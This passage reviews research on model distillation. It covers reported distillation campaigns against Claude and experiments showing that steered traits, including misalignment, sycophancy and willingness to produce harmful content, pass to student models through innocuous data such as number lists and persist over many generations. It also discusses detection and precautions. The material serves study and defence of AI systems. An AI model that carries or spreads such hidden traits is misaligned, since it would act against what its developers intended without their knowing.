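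Models sometimes tell users that another company made them. This is weak evidence of distillation, though people often take it as proof. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot gives its name, and a model could learn to repeat that name from those pages. The evidence would be stronger if the model also reproduced unusual mistakes that rarely appear on the web.

Anthropic has made the most detailed allegations about rivals training on its outputs. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*,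 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's summary of that disclosure, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign.

US agencies have separately accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither set of disclosures measures how much the practice contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The Chinese newspaper Global Times published a rebuttal, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime. He attributes the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and says distillation is common in the industry.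 Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

Even if every allegation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't show which ones a company used for training or whether any trait transferred. Claude and Qwen presumably have different base models, so the traits most likely to transfer are those that ordinary prose can convey. Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards are unlikely to transfer to models built this way.

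### Persistence over generations

In the simplest model of a chain, each student keeps a fixed share of its teacher's trait. If that share is 60%, about 8% of the original trait (0.6⁵) remains after five rounds and 0.6% after ten.

A student model can plausibly acquire 60% of its teacher's behavioural shift in a single round of distillation. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered teachers to different degrees, trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless requests, and tested both on requests for harmful content. The students acquired up to 61% of the teacher's shift in Qwen2.5, but only 25% to 32% in Llama-2. If every round transferred the Llama-2 share, at most about 0.3% of the original shift would remain after five rounds. However, the study measured only one round, and later rounds may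 transfer a different share.

Vo and colleagues ran an experiment with ten generations of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that expressed a preference for owls, then had this teacher continue 30,000 number lists. They removed every reply that contained words and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest. That student wrote the lists for the next fresh copy, and so on. The preference faded much more slowly than the simple chain predicts.

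| | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chain, 60% kept each round | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| Answers naming the owl (Vo and colleagues) | 56% | About 30% | 21% |
| Invented two-part trait | 56% | 33% | 22% |

None of the original model's 300 answers mentioned an owl. The teacher named the owl every time, so the first round removed 44% of the effect. After that, each round kept an average of 86% of the remaining effect up to the fifth generation and 93% from then on.

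The last row of the table shows one possible reason. Suppose half of the teacher's trait passes badly through number lists, with 20% surviving each round, and the other half passes well, with 92% surviving. The first round removes most of the half that passes badly, and later rounds lose little because most of what remains passes well. This would fit the theory that a student acquires only the part of the teacher's change that shows in the carrier data. The percentages were chosen to resemble the results, so the match doesn't show that the explanation is right.

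The slow decay may not be typical. The researchers ran only three chains, all with one base model, and chose two of the teachers because their replies passed the filter at a high rate. Among eight teachers that all named the owl in every answer, the pass rate ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest rate left its student only about 440 lists, and the preference did not carry over. Ten rounds are also too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear or settle at a low level.

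Traits that are visible in the training text can last even longer. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as misalignment, sycophancy or a mystical manner, and repeatedly trained fresh copies on the previous model's answers. The traits mostly weakened or stayed level. With enough data, the mystical manner lasted at least 20 rounds with little change, which would be impossible if 40% of it were lost each round. Other runs faded quickly. One superstitious persona had almost vanished by the sixth round, after the researchers added two examples to a first dataset of 24.

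Traits rarely grew stronger in these experiments. Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents written by earlier models, the test that most resembles a web full of model-written text. A trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 12 of 270 runs. When traits grew, the models usually wrote worse, and one ended up producing little except lucky emojis. The tests were far smaller than pretraining, so they offer only modest reassurance about shared corpora.

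Traits grew much more reliably when each model continued training from the previous model's weights. Each model was trained to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's, so every round moved it further from the original. Some runs ended with an extreme form of the trait. When each round restarted from the original weights instead, growth mostly disappeared.

A trait can also get stronger when the carrier changes. In the photograph experiment, the Qwen3-VL students that had learned from image choices wrote captions for new pictures, and fresh students learned from the captions. The relative likelihood of the owl answer was about 1.4 times as high as in neutral controls in the first generation and 2.1 times as high in the second. The second figure is less certain because the control students differed more from one another.

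### Precautions and their evidence

Good evidence supports choosing a teacher from another lineage when the data carrying the trait is a number list or a choice between near-identical images. The evidence is much weaker for the data developers normally use, since traits can pass between families through prose, selected preference data and full output probabilities. The new teacher will also have faults, and models from different companies already share many mistakes. Developers who try this should check the teacher's base model, because two teachers from different companies may both be built on Qwen.

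Mixing several teachers is more speculative. Chauhan and Shah greatly reduced transfer by averaging the outputs of unrelated teachers, but they tested only small digit classifiers, and the averaging also destroyed the skill that the student was supposed to learn. A language-model developer would more likely pool text from several models. Whether hidden traits in such a mixture would dilute, interfere with or reinforce one another is an open question, according to Vo and colleagues. Mixing also can't help with a fault that all the teachers inherited from the same ancestor.

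The evidence is better for restarting from a clean checkpoint, which mostly stopped traits from growing in the preference-training experiments by Roe and colleagues. But Vo and colleagues restarted from the same base model in every round, and the owl preference still lasted ten rounds. Restarting therefore seems to prevent runaway growth but doesn't remove a trait that is still in the training data.

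Developers should also test students under more than one system prompt. The tenth-generation students named the owl in 38 of 180 answers with Qwen's default prompt, but never with an empty one. Yet when Vo and colleagues strongly steered the base model with a vector taken from such a student, it named the owl in 19% of its answers with the empty prompt, while vectors from control students produced no owls. This steering check needs no access to the teacher, but it worked here because the researchers knew to look for owls.
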